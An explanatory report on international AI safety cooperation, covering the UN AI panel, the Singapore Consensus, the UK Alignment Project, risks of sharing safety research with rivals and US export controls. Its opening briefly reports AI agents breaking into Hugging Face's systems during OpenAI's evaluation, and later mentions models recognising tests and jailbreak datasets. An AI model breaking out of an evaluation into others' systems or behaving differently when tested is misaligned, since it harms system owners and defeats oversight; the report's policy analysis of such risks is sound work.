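The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven fields, including farming, the economy, human rights and child safety. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

In September the panel added a brief on AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping the agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control such systems, but it does not predict a severe loss of control.

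Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, is meant to explain where experts disagree and why. A consensus rule makes each published finding harder to attack, but in a young field it risks leaving out disputed questions, which are often the ones a government most needs explained.

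The panel's independence is disputed too. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide the panel, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet by his account four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Candidates have to disclose such interests, but the resolution doesn't disqualify anyone for having them. A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

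The lack of detailed procedures makes this worse. Governments couldn't agree on any, so they left the panel's leaders to write their own. Before the members began work, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

### What the climate panel's procedure would add

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. They help choose the questions and review the drafts, and their delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and for the longer report it summarizes.

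The main benefit is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate accepted, so negotiators from hostile countries can start from the same text and argue about what to do. Neither AI body can offer this. The American government could reject any finding of the UN panel without contradicting itself, because it has opposed the panel since its members were appointed.

The procedure is slow. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, according to Oweke, who adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A report on AI that took six years and came out in July 2026 would have been started more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Delegates also have reason to soften sentences that embarrass their governments, and under a consensus rule one determined delegation can delay approval. The United States and China, whose companies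 make almost all the leading models, would both have that power over a summary of AI risks.

A compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy might be possible. Before the UN settled its panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council would then review it.

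Line-by-line approval makes the most sense when the evidence changes slowly and governments are about to negotiate over it. Evidence about AI changes quickly, so giving the chair the final say looks like the better rule for now, although it relies heavily on trust in one person.

### How the Singapore Consensus took shape

A research agenda sets out what researchers should study next. The most international one for AI safety came from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended.

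*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight academics, including Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing lists of priorities from UK AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The organisers sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments, keeping to points of broad agreement. Contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

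The contributors nonetheless include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance staff contributed to a second edition in 2026. No contributor to either edition lists CAISI, the American member of the Network, as an affiliation.

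Song and colleagues sort technical safety problems into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of social effects, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers methods for building a trustworthy system. Researchers have to specify how it should behave, design it to behave that way, and check whether it does.
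- **Control** covers what people do once the system is running, such as monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong.

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as "the system". For example, a company might put a filter in front of a chatbot to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a form of control if the system is the language model alone, but designing it is part of development if the system includes the filter.

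The second edition followed a two-day meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that aren't prevented. This had been a subsection of the control area in 2025, and they made it a separate area because of a growing number of real incidents. They also gave more attention to models that recognise when they are being tested and to safeguards for models that anyone can download.

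### Research that competitors want to share

Both editions describe "areas of mutual interest", an idea taken from Bucknall and colleagues. These are areas where a developer gains by sharing safety work even with a competitor. The standard comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share information about aviation safety. A crash of either company's plane hurts both, because it makes passengers afraid of flying.

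Suggested areas for cooperation on AI include risk thresholds (the points at which a developer should stop or add safeguards), risk management standards, and some evaluations and verification methods. Two companies can measure danger in the same way without giving each other their models.

Claims about which research is safe to share became more cautious within a year. In 2025, Song and colleagues described research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described research with "minimal downside risks", and their summary adds an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The change is sensible because a whole field can't be treated as safe to share. Some evaluations, such as those for biological weapons, contain information that a government would never give a rival.

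The aviation comparison has another weakness. An airline crash is public, and investigators usually find out whose aircraft failed. When a company's model helps a criminal, the company may be the only one that knows, and it may stay silent rather than share a lesson that would also help its competitors.

### Whether money followed the agenda

Singapore organised the meetings partly to increase investment in safety research, but there is little sign that the first one did. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues list what changed between the two editions but do not credit any funding to the first. They still "hope" that the agenda will inform research funding, and they write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

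The British-led Alignment Project began three months after the first Singapore meeting, but UK AISI's announcement of the first grants doesn't mention the Singapore Consensus. UK AISI already had its own list of priorities before the meeting, and the Singapore committee used it as source material, so any influence probably ran from the British list to the Consensus.

The agenda might also be too broad to guide funding. The 2026 edition sets out urgent work in seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control, but doesn't rank them or attach budgets, so a funder with £20 million still has to decide what to leave out. A hundred people from competing companies and countries can agree on a long list more easily than on which items to cut.

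### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project funds alignment research. It started in July 2025 with £15 million. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, two British public funders, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Australia's institute, OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

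The American government isn't a partner in the UK's AI alignment project, though the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding, about one in 13 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

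Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Winners could also receive computing time and advice from the institute's own researchers.

UK AISI calls the fund global, and neither its announcement nor its project overview lists eligible countries. The 60 funded projects came from eight countries, a narrower range than the applications, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This may be because the strongest teams work in those countries or because applicants there knew how to write a convincing proposal for a British government panel, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

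Three of the awards show what the money buys:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes explanations and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember about its users and what it should forget, since forgetting can change how it behaves.
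- Two Stanford researchers are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible models will come out. The outcomes of their method should follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this helps people to steer training towards safer models.

From their descriptions, none of these projects requires one government to show another anything secret.

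Companies that build the most powerful models help to pay for this research, so they might influence it. OpenAI has said that its contribution won't affect the choice of projects, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. UK AISI oversees the selection, which gives that claim some support. But a company can still affect a field without selecting projects, for example if researchers avoid topics that might annoy a future funder.

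The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 UK AISI announced that applications for a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's overview, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The overview also describes the £27 million as "awarded", whereas the February announcement called it "available". If the whole sum went to the first round, the average project received about £450,000 and nothing was left for a second.

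### One pot or national shares

Partners in a joint fund can put all their money into a common pot and support the best proposals from any country, or they can choose projects together while each country pays only for its own researchers.

Suppose Britain and Canada each contribute £5 million, and reviewers pick the ten best proposals at £1 million each. Eight are British and two are Canadian. A common pot pays for all ten, but £3 million of Canadian taxpayers' money goes to British universities. With national shares, where each country funds only its own researchers, Britain can pay for five of its projects, and the other three go unfunded. Canada pays for its two and has £3 million left, which it can keep or spend on proposals that the reviewers ranked lower.

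A common pot funds better research, but national shares, where each country pays only its own researchers, are easier to defend in parliament. Shares also let a country take part if its laws forbid it to pay foreign institutions. However, if a project funded this way has teams in two countries and one government withdraws, that country's team loses its funding and the other may not be able to finish alone.

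The Alignment Project is closer to a common pot, because one process selected all the winners. It has government backers from three countries and winners from eight, so researchers in at least five countries received support without their own governments contributing. But not all partners contribute cash. They can offer grants, cloud computing or venture capital, as DIGIT reported at the launch, and credits for one company's computers are less flexible than money.

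Such a fund works best among countries that don't mind whose researchers win the grants. Britain, Canada and Australia are close allies, and American companies and foundations supply much of the rest of the money. A fund shared by the United States and China would probably need to spend each country's contribution on its own laboratories, since neither government could easily justify paying the other's.

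### Agreement or research

Most of these efforts arguably produce agreement but very little research. The two scientific assessments summarise others' work. The Singapore Consensus only coordinates research, and its participants may not work on the priorities it lists at all.

These four documents are also less independent of one another than they look, so their agreement shouldn't count as four separate opinions. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped to lead both Singapore meetings. He co-wrote the paper behind the "areas of mutual interest", sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and founded one of the organisations it funds. UK AISI's account of the selection doesn't give that board a role, and nothing suggests that he influenced the award.

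Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A longer list of research questions won't create those incentives.

The strongest argument for joint scientific reports is that many governments can't review the research themselves. The UN panel, which sent its report to all 193 member states, warned in July that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems independently. A ministry with two AI specialists gets more from a reliable summary of what experts agree on than from another experiment.

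An agenda can also save money by identifying problems that don't need much more research. On sexual images of children, for instance, the 2026 edition describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards, so a funder could reasonably spend its next grant on another problem.

These replies are more convincing for the reports than for the research agenda, the Singapore Consensus. The reports have readers who need them even if no joint action follows. The Consensus was meant to change what people study and fund, and so far there is little evidence that it has.

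The grants produce research, but not necessarily collaboration across borders. A British-run fund can support two professors who both work at Stanford. To make them collaborate with anyone abroad, the fund would have to favour teams from more than one country, and UK AISI doesn't list that among its criteria.

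## What a joint safety project can give away

A researcher who wants to work with a laboratory in a rival country can find plenty of official advice about the partner: check its name against sanctions lists, ask about military links, think about who might misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues found that little of this advice deals with the technology itself, so it gives a researcher few ways to tell a harmless AI project from a risky one. They describe four ways in which joint safety research could hurt a country that takes part:

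- It could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could improve the rival's systems more than the country's own.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid.
- It could give the partner a chance to do deliberate harm.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot using people's ratings of answers. A separate "reward model" learns from the ratings to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters mark down instructions for making a bomb, but they also mark down muddled explanations and programs that don't run, so the same training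 makes the chatbot both safer and more useful.

The method also works for any set of values. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary on what Americans can safely discuss with Chinese experts, points out that a developer could use it to make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Communist Party ideology.

Some researchers have admitted the problem in their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, includes a questionnaire about side effects. The paper expresses hope that better feedback methods will help with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, but concedes that better reward models might also speed up AI progress in general. This admission carries more weight than the same charge from a critic, although it is only a prediction.

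*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these gains "capabilities externalities" and recommends that researchers report them next to the safety results. For example, two training methods might each cut harmful answers by 30%, while the first raises the model's mathematics score by 1% and the second raises it by 20%. They would look equally good in a paper that reported only safety, but a country with a lead would much rather share the first.

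The choice of goal also affects what a project gives away. Training a model to give more correct answers makes it more truthful, but also more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* therefore advises safety researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

Interpretability research can also spill over into model design. According to RAND, discoveries about the inner workings of models have in a few cases inspired new basic components that make models more efficient, though no safer. The resulting models need less computing power to run or train, which helps developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

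*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that some safety measures may work only with advanced AI. A partner with weaker models might then need further help to use them. If the stronger partner wanted the weaker partner's systems to be safe, it would have to decide whether to provide that help.

### Gains that favour the rival

Progress that reaches everyone at once may not change who is ahead. A leading country has more to fear from a project in which its partner learns something the leader already knew.

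A joint safety project can give away elicitation techniques, which are methods for getting a model's best performance in a test. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to show that a testing technique can be used directly in a product. If one institute knows such a technique and its partner doesn't, a joint test may reveal it and narrow the gap between their countries' models.

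An institute gives nothing away by privately sharing a technique that is already public. The Network, for example, published detailed advice on tuning prompts and settings in its July 2026 guidance.

A test can help a rival even if it is shared without any elicitation techniques. A developer trying to build a model that breaks into computers needs to know whether each new version is better than the last, and a good hacking test measures that. The developer could also use the test to train the model.

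### Secrets and sabotage

Some safety research requires information that governments protect for other reasons. Suppose a team wants to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted hacker could do to a country's electricity supply. A realistic test has to imitate the control systems the country uses, including their weak points. A foreign partner who sees the test learns how those systems work. Even the table of contents could help an attacker, because it shows which installations worry the people who wrote the test.

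Joint work can make sabotage easier for a partner with bad intentions. Two countries might write a program together to confirm how much computing power a data centre has used. An engineer from one country could hide a backdoor in it that lets their government make the program report a lower figure. The other country would then be worse off than with no program, because it would trust a false reading. A partner could also use computing time meant for safety experiments to build something harmful.

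### How the risks differ between research areas

Bucknall and colleagues applied the four risks to four areas where governments already cooperate or where experts have urged them to. By "protocols" they mean written procedures and good practice, such as rules for reporting accidents. By "infrastructure" they mean the tools and computers that researchers use. Their ratings and reasons are as follows:

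| Area | More capable AI everywhere | A stronger rival | Other secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and rarely improves the system | Minimal: partners can check only properties that both already know about | Minimal to moderate: hardware methods may require sensitive details | Minimal to moderate: a backdoor could fake compliance, but open code and rewards for finding bugs help to expose it |
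| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can avoid security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help ordinary AI development | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools, but its partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may mean describing them | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant a backdoor |
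| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: tests measure ability but may include ways to raise it | Minimal to moderate: partners learn elicitation methods | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: shared questions offer little opening, but access to a model offers more |

None of the ratings is higher than moderate. Verification is rated half a step better than evaluation on three of the risks and no better on deliberate harm. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they didn't weigh the benefits of each area, so a riskier joint evaluation could be worth doing, while a protocol that gives nothing away might achieve nothing. Bucknall and colleagues say that countries shouldn't avoid the two harder areas.

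#### Why verification looks easier

If China says it trained a model with a certain amount of computing power, an American inspector who confirms the figure learns only that China told the truth. The partners can also agree beforehand on how much the inspector may see. For example, the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, allows the aircraft to carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

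The argument is weaker for the hardware that would do the checking. Designers of a measuring device for an AI chip may need to know the chip in detail, and chip designs are among the things the United States most wants to keep from China. Some proposals would avoid this problem with a device that works with any chip. But inspectors inside a data centre could still see what security equipment protects it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's similar finding that sharing more complex nuclear safety devices takes more trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

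This complicates the idea that rivals would trust a device more if their engineers designed it together. The lower in the hardware they start, the more they may have to reveal about their chips. Their security services could therefore object most strongly to the version that the rivals would trust most.

Formal verification, in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, may also reveal properties that the system's developers hadn't noticed. Partners can leave out such methods, but they then lose a possible way to get stronger guarantees.

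#### Why protocols look easier

Protocols have the lowest risk ratings because people can agree on what a developer should achieve without discussing how to achieve it. A requirement to protect model weights from theft, for example, gives away nothing. The risk grows as the text becomes more specific, and a detailed standard for protecting weights might reveal weaknesses in a company's current defences.

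Politics is the bigger difficulty. World Trade Organisation rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so that countries don't favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors can use these rules to justify making foreign companies in China follow telecommunications standards that those same actors promoted. They describe such misuse as the exception, and think that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

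The Network's guidance is a protocol, because it records good practice, but much of it is about elicitation, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as one of the sensitive parts of evaluation.

#### Differences within each area

Testing programs such as Inspect and Moonshot reveal little about national systems, while a shared computing cluster is far easier to misuse. But what a project gives away may depend more on its subject than on its category. Tests for biased or false statements don't require state secrets, while tests for chemical weapons may. The Network's hacking exercise used existing puzzles, so no member had to disclose which of its own computer systems it was worried about.

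Later proposals have moved into the areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated as harder. The 2026 Singapore Consensus counts some evaluations among its "areas of mutual interest" and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support. Its urgent priorities include harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon. These subjects led Bucknall and colleagues to rate the risk of exposing secrets as moderate.

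*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes that countries jointly build testing platforms, benchmark datasets and libraries of risk assessment tools to support national regulators that lack them. This is a real benefit that the ratings do not include, but it requires work in both of the harder areas.

These proposals extend the framework but don't test it. There appears to be no published study comparing the ratings with what partners actually learned from a joint project. Such a study would be hard to do because a government that had lost a secret would have little reason to announce it.

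### A bargain that spillover can break

Even when no secrets are at stake, countries tend to spend too little on safety research. Once someone publishes a safety method, anyone can use it, so each country has a reason to free-ride by waiting for another to pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such research has high fixed costs, which funders must pay before they know whether it will succeed.

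Suppose a safety result is worth 6 to each of two countries and costs 8 to produce. A country that pays for it alone loses 2, so neither country will fund it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 4 and comes out 2 ahead.

Now suppose that one country leads in AI and that the project also makes its rival stronger, which costs the leader 3. The leader's result falls from a gain of 2 to a loss of 1, and it refuses. Several changes could bring it back:

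| Situation | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no spillover | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Spillover costs the leader 3 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| A narrower topic cuts that loss to 1 | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| The rival pays 5.5 and the leader 2.5 | 6 − 2.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 |
| A third country joins and all pay equally | about 0.3 | about 3.3 |
| An accident makes the result worth 7.5 to the leader | 7.5 − 4 − 3 = 0.5 | 2 |

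The figures for the rival exclude any benefit it gets from becoming stronger. The row with a third country was calculated under the assumption that that country's participation causes the leader no additional loss.

As the table of risks shows, the leader has less to lose if the project has a narrower topic, such as writing a reporting standard instead of testing hacking skills. Technical methods that hide a model or its data from the partner could have the same effect.

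The rival won't pay more than the 6 that the result is worth to it, so the leader has to pay at least 2. If the leader loses 4 or more from the spillover, no split of the bill leaves both countries better off.

If the rival also values its extra strength at, say, 3, the whole project is worth 9 to it and costs 8, so it would pay for everything itself. Blomquist and colleagues use the economists' term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they provide a public good whatever others do.

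In that case the leader can't prevent the spillover by staying out. If the rival publishes the safety result, the leader gains 6 and loses 3 without contributing to the work. If the rival keeps it secret, the leader loses 3, which is worse than the loss of 1 from joining. So refusing makes sense only if the rival couldn't or wouldn't do the work alone.

Companies have the same problem, but a government can force them to share costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI firms to insure through a company they own together would in effect make them partners in safety research. No authority can impose such a scheme on the United States and China.

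### The dispute over sharing with rivals

Supporters of sharing point out that AI accidents cross borders. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels introduces a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice by recalling the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war. China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, similarly argued in 2025 that if the risks affect everyone, preventing accidents is in everyone's interest.

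RAND accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese systems but doubts that this justifies sharing technical methods. One of its arguments is that making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it. Chinese organisations might put AI that is somewhat safer, but still unreliable, into weapons or other critical systems where they would not otherwise dare to use it. American officials had the same worry about helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons.

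An obvious objection is that China's researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods anyway. RAND largely accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. The same objection applies to the leader in the worked example, whose refusal achieves little if the rival soon makes the discovery itself.

#### When safety gains disappear

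In 2022, Robert Trager, who later co-wrote the paper with Bucknall, developed a mathematical model of the "brakes" problem with four colleagues. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, in which each company chooses between safety and performance. A breakthrough lets a company be safer at the same level of performance, but competition may push it to use the improvement to increase performance instead.

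For example, a company may accept a 4% chance of disaster to keep up with its competitors. A new safety method, shared with everyone, cuts the risk of its current system to 2%. The company then builds a more powerful system that brings the risk back to 4%, so the method has not made anyone safer.

This doesn't happen if companies have already pushed performance as far as they can afford to. They then can't trade the new safety for more performance, so the risk falls. The model therefore oddly implies that a small safety improvement may do more good if it goes to a reckless rival than to a fairly careful one. For careful companies, only very large improvements are sure to help.

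The result weakens the case for sharing for a reason the four risks don't cover. A method might reveal no secrets and still be worth much less than 6 to the leader, because the rival's systems end up as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation concludes that technical safety research may need to come with better governance. The model leaves out the possibility that safety gains encourage companies to invent ways to raise performance further, which could erode more of the benefit.

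#### Whether a lead buys safety

The case for guarding a lead is strongest if the leader would use it to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two competing companies. Safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and each company decides how fast to develop AI. The paper studies a pattern in which the company behind always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

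In this model, a leader that helps its rival catch up shortens its own pause. But the model assumes that safety research always advances at the same rate, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of joint research expect, which is that companies would make faster progress on safety by working together.

A country in the lead also might not slow down, and guarding its lead could make that lead dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if each country placed enormous value on being first, a race would take time and money away from safety research and make cooperation on it much harder.

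Experimental evidence gives some support to this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race where unsafe development was a way to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Keeping a rival behind may therefore give the leader time to be careful while pushing the rival to take risks. The participants were playing a game, though, and didn't have to answer to generals and voters, as a government that has fallen behind does.

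*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country can protect itself without racing. Deterrence could give everyone more time, and cooperation would improve the chance of solving the safety problems in that time. The paper also claims that cooperation makes an opponent less likely to gain a decisive advantage, but that depends on what the countries share. Joint work on elicitation could narrow the leader's advantage, while an agreed way to count computing power probably wouldn't.

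The two camps are closest on incident reporting. China Daily proposes starting with shared records of AI failures and vulnerabilities. RAND lists incident reporting among the less technical, lower-risk topics, and thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three existing AI regulations all require some form of it. Reports of vulnerabilities need more care than counts of accidents, because a description of how someone got a model to write malicious code also shows other attackers what to try, at least until the developer fixes the fault.

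## Export controls and sanctions

An American export lawyer would ask whether the researchers on a joint project meant to publish their work and, if not, what they were transferring and to whom. Whether the project involved verification or evaluation, a distinction Bucknall and colleagues use to sort such projects, would hardly matter.

A researcher would start with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover ordinary goods, software and technical knowledge as well as items with military uses. The State Department sets separate rules for weapons, and the Treasury for sanctions. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns that a project may have to comply with more than one set of rules.

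### What a researcher has to find out

It helps to establish early whether the work counts as published, since published work is usually outside the EAR. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online legal code, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The definition also covers a manuscript, algorithm or dataset that isn't public yet when a researcher sends it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as she intends it to become public if they accept it.

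A related exclusion covers fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as scientific, engineering or mathematical research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly" among researchers. The team must also have accepted no limits meant to protect business secrets or national security. The results are outside the EAR if the team intends to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal accepts the work.

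University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* explains that researchers don't have to work at a university to use the EAR exclusion. An AI company's safety team can therefore use it for work that it plans to publish. The weapons rules, however, limit their version of the exclusion to accredited American institutions.

The exclusion covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a university its private testing software for a study, the software stays under the EAR even though the resulting paper doesn't. A result also loses the exclusion once a researcher or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary, and the EAR then apply to it as they would to any other software or technology.

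Some reviews before publication leave researchers free to publish. A sponsor may check a draft for proprietary information it supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. Scientists at a federal agency may go through the agency's own clearance. But if a sponsor had a general right to suppress findings, the researchers would no longer be free to publish.

Even when the EAR do apply, a researcher often needs no licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items and classifies everything else as EAR99. EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or certain listed organisations.

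If an item is on the control list, whether it needs a licence depends on who receives it and where that person is from. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, so emailing a file to Toronto counts. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the United States. Source code is the program as people write it, and object code is the version that a machine runs. A laboratory at Stanford might need a licence to show a visiting foreign student the source code of a controlled program, but not to let him run the object code. Emailing him the object code after he had gone home would be an ordinary export.

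The deemed export rule exempts American citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, which describes a release as an export to the person's "country or countries of nationality". Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives the regulation's own, narrower test, which is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who grew up in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian under this rule, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the weapons rules.

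The researcher also has to check the restricted party lists. BIS's Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) names people and bodies with whom Americans can do almost no business. BIS explains in a published answer that the Entity List's licensing requirements don't apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American professor can therefore write a publishable paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, but may need a licence to send that colleague an unpublished program.

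### Four objects from one project

Suppose researchers in California, Toronto and Beijing study how easily people can trick an unreleased American model into helping with fraud. They write a paper and code to run the tests, and collect a dataset of successful jailbreak prompts. The company that owns the model holds its weights.

The paper is the easy case because the team intends to publish it. Drafts can go back and forth between the three cities unless the company can veto the findings or an author works for an organisation on the SDN list. The export exclusion does not protect against Treasury sanctions.

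The dataset is also exempt if the team plans to release it, because the definition of published material expressly includes datasets. But a careful team may hold back prompts that still work, which ends the exemption. Its American members then have to check the rules before they send the file to Beijing or open it to a Chinese student in their own laboratory. They would probably need no licence, since nothing on the control list obviously describes a file of prompts. A lawyer could even argue that the file falls outside the EAR because it isn't "technology", which the regulations define, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

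Export controls give research teams an awkward incentive to post their attacks online, because a team that keeps them private to protect the public may need a lawyer to deal with export rules that publishing would avoid.

Whether the EAR covers the dataset while publication is delayed is also unclear. Security researchers often wait some weeks before publishing a flaw so that the developer can fix it. Research can qualify for the exclusion again once every restriction on publishing it has expired, but a delay for repairs isn't among the reviews that the regulations say don't affect the exclusion. The cautious reading is that the dataset is subject to the EAR during the wait and excluded afterwards.

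The export rules for evaluation code depend on how the team built it. Anyone may share Inspect or Moonshot, the open-source toolkits that the Network's testers use. Private code needs a classification, and most of it probably belongs in EAR99. Tests of hacking ability deserve more care because the control list includes some tools for digital forensics and for breaking encryption. Software posted online is generally outside the EAR, but encryption software must also meet further conditions.

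### Model weights after the January 2025 rule

The weights are the hardest of the four objects, and the law on them changed in November 2026.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a class to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights under an exception, though not to countries under an American arms embargo.

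In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't repeal it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

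BIS ended this uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when it formally withdrew most of the January 2025 rule and removed class 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

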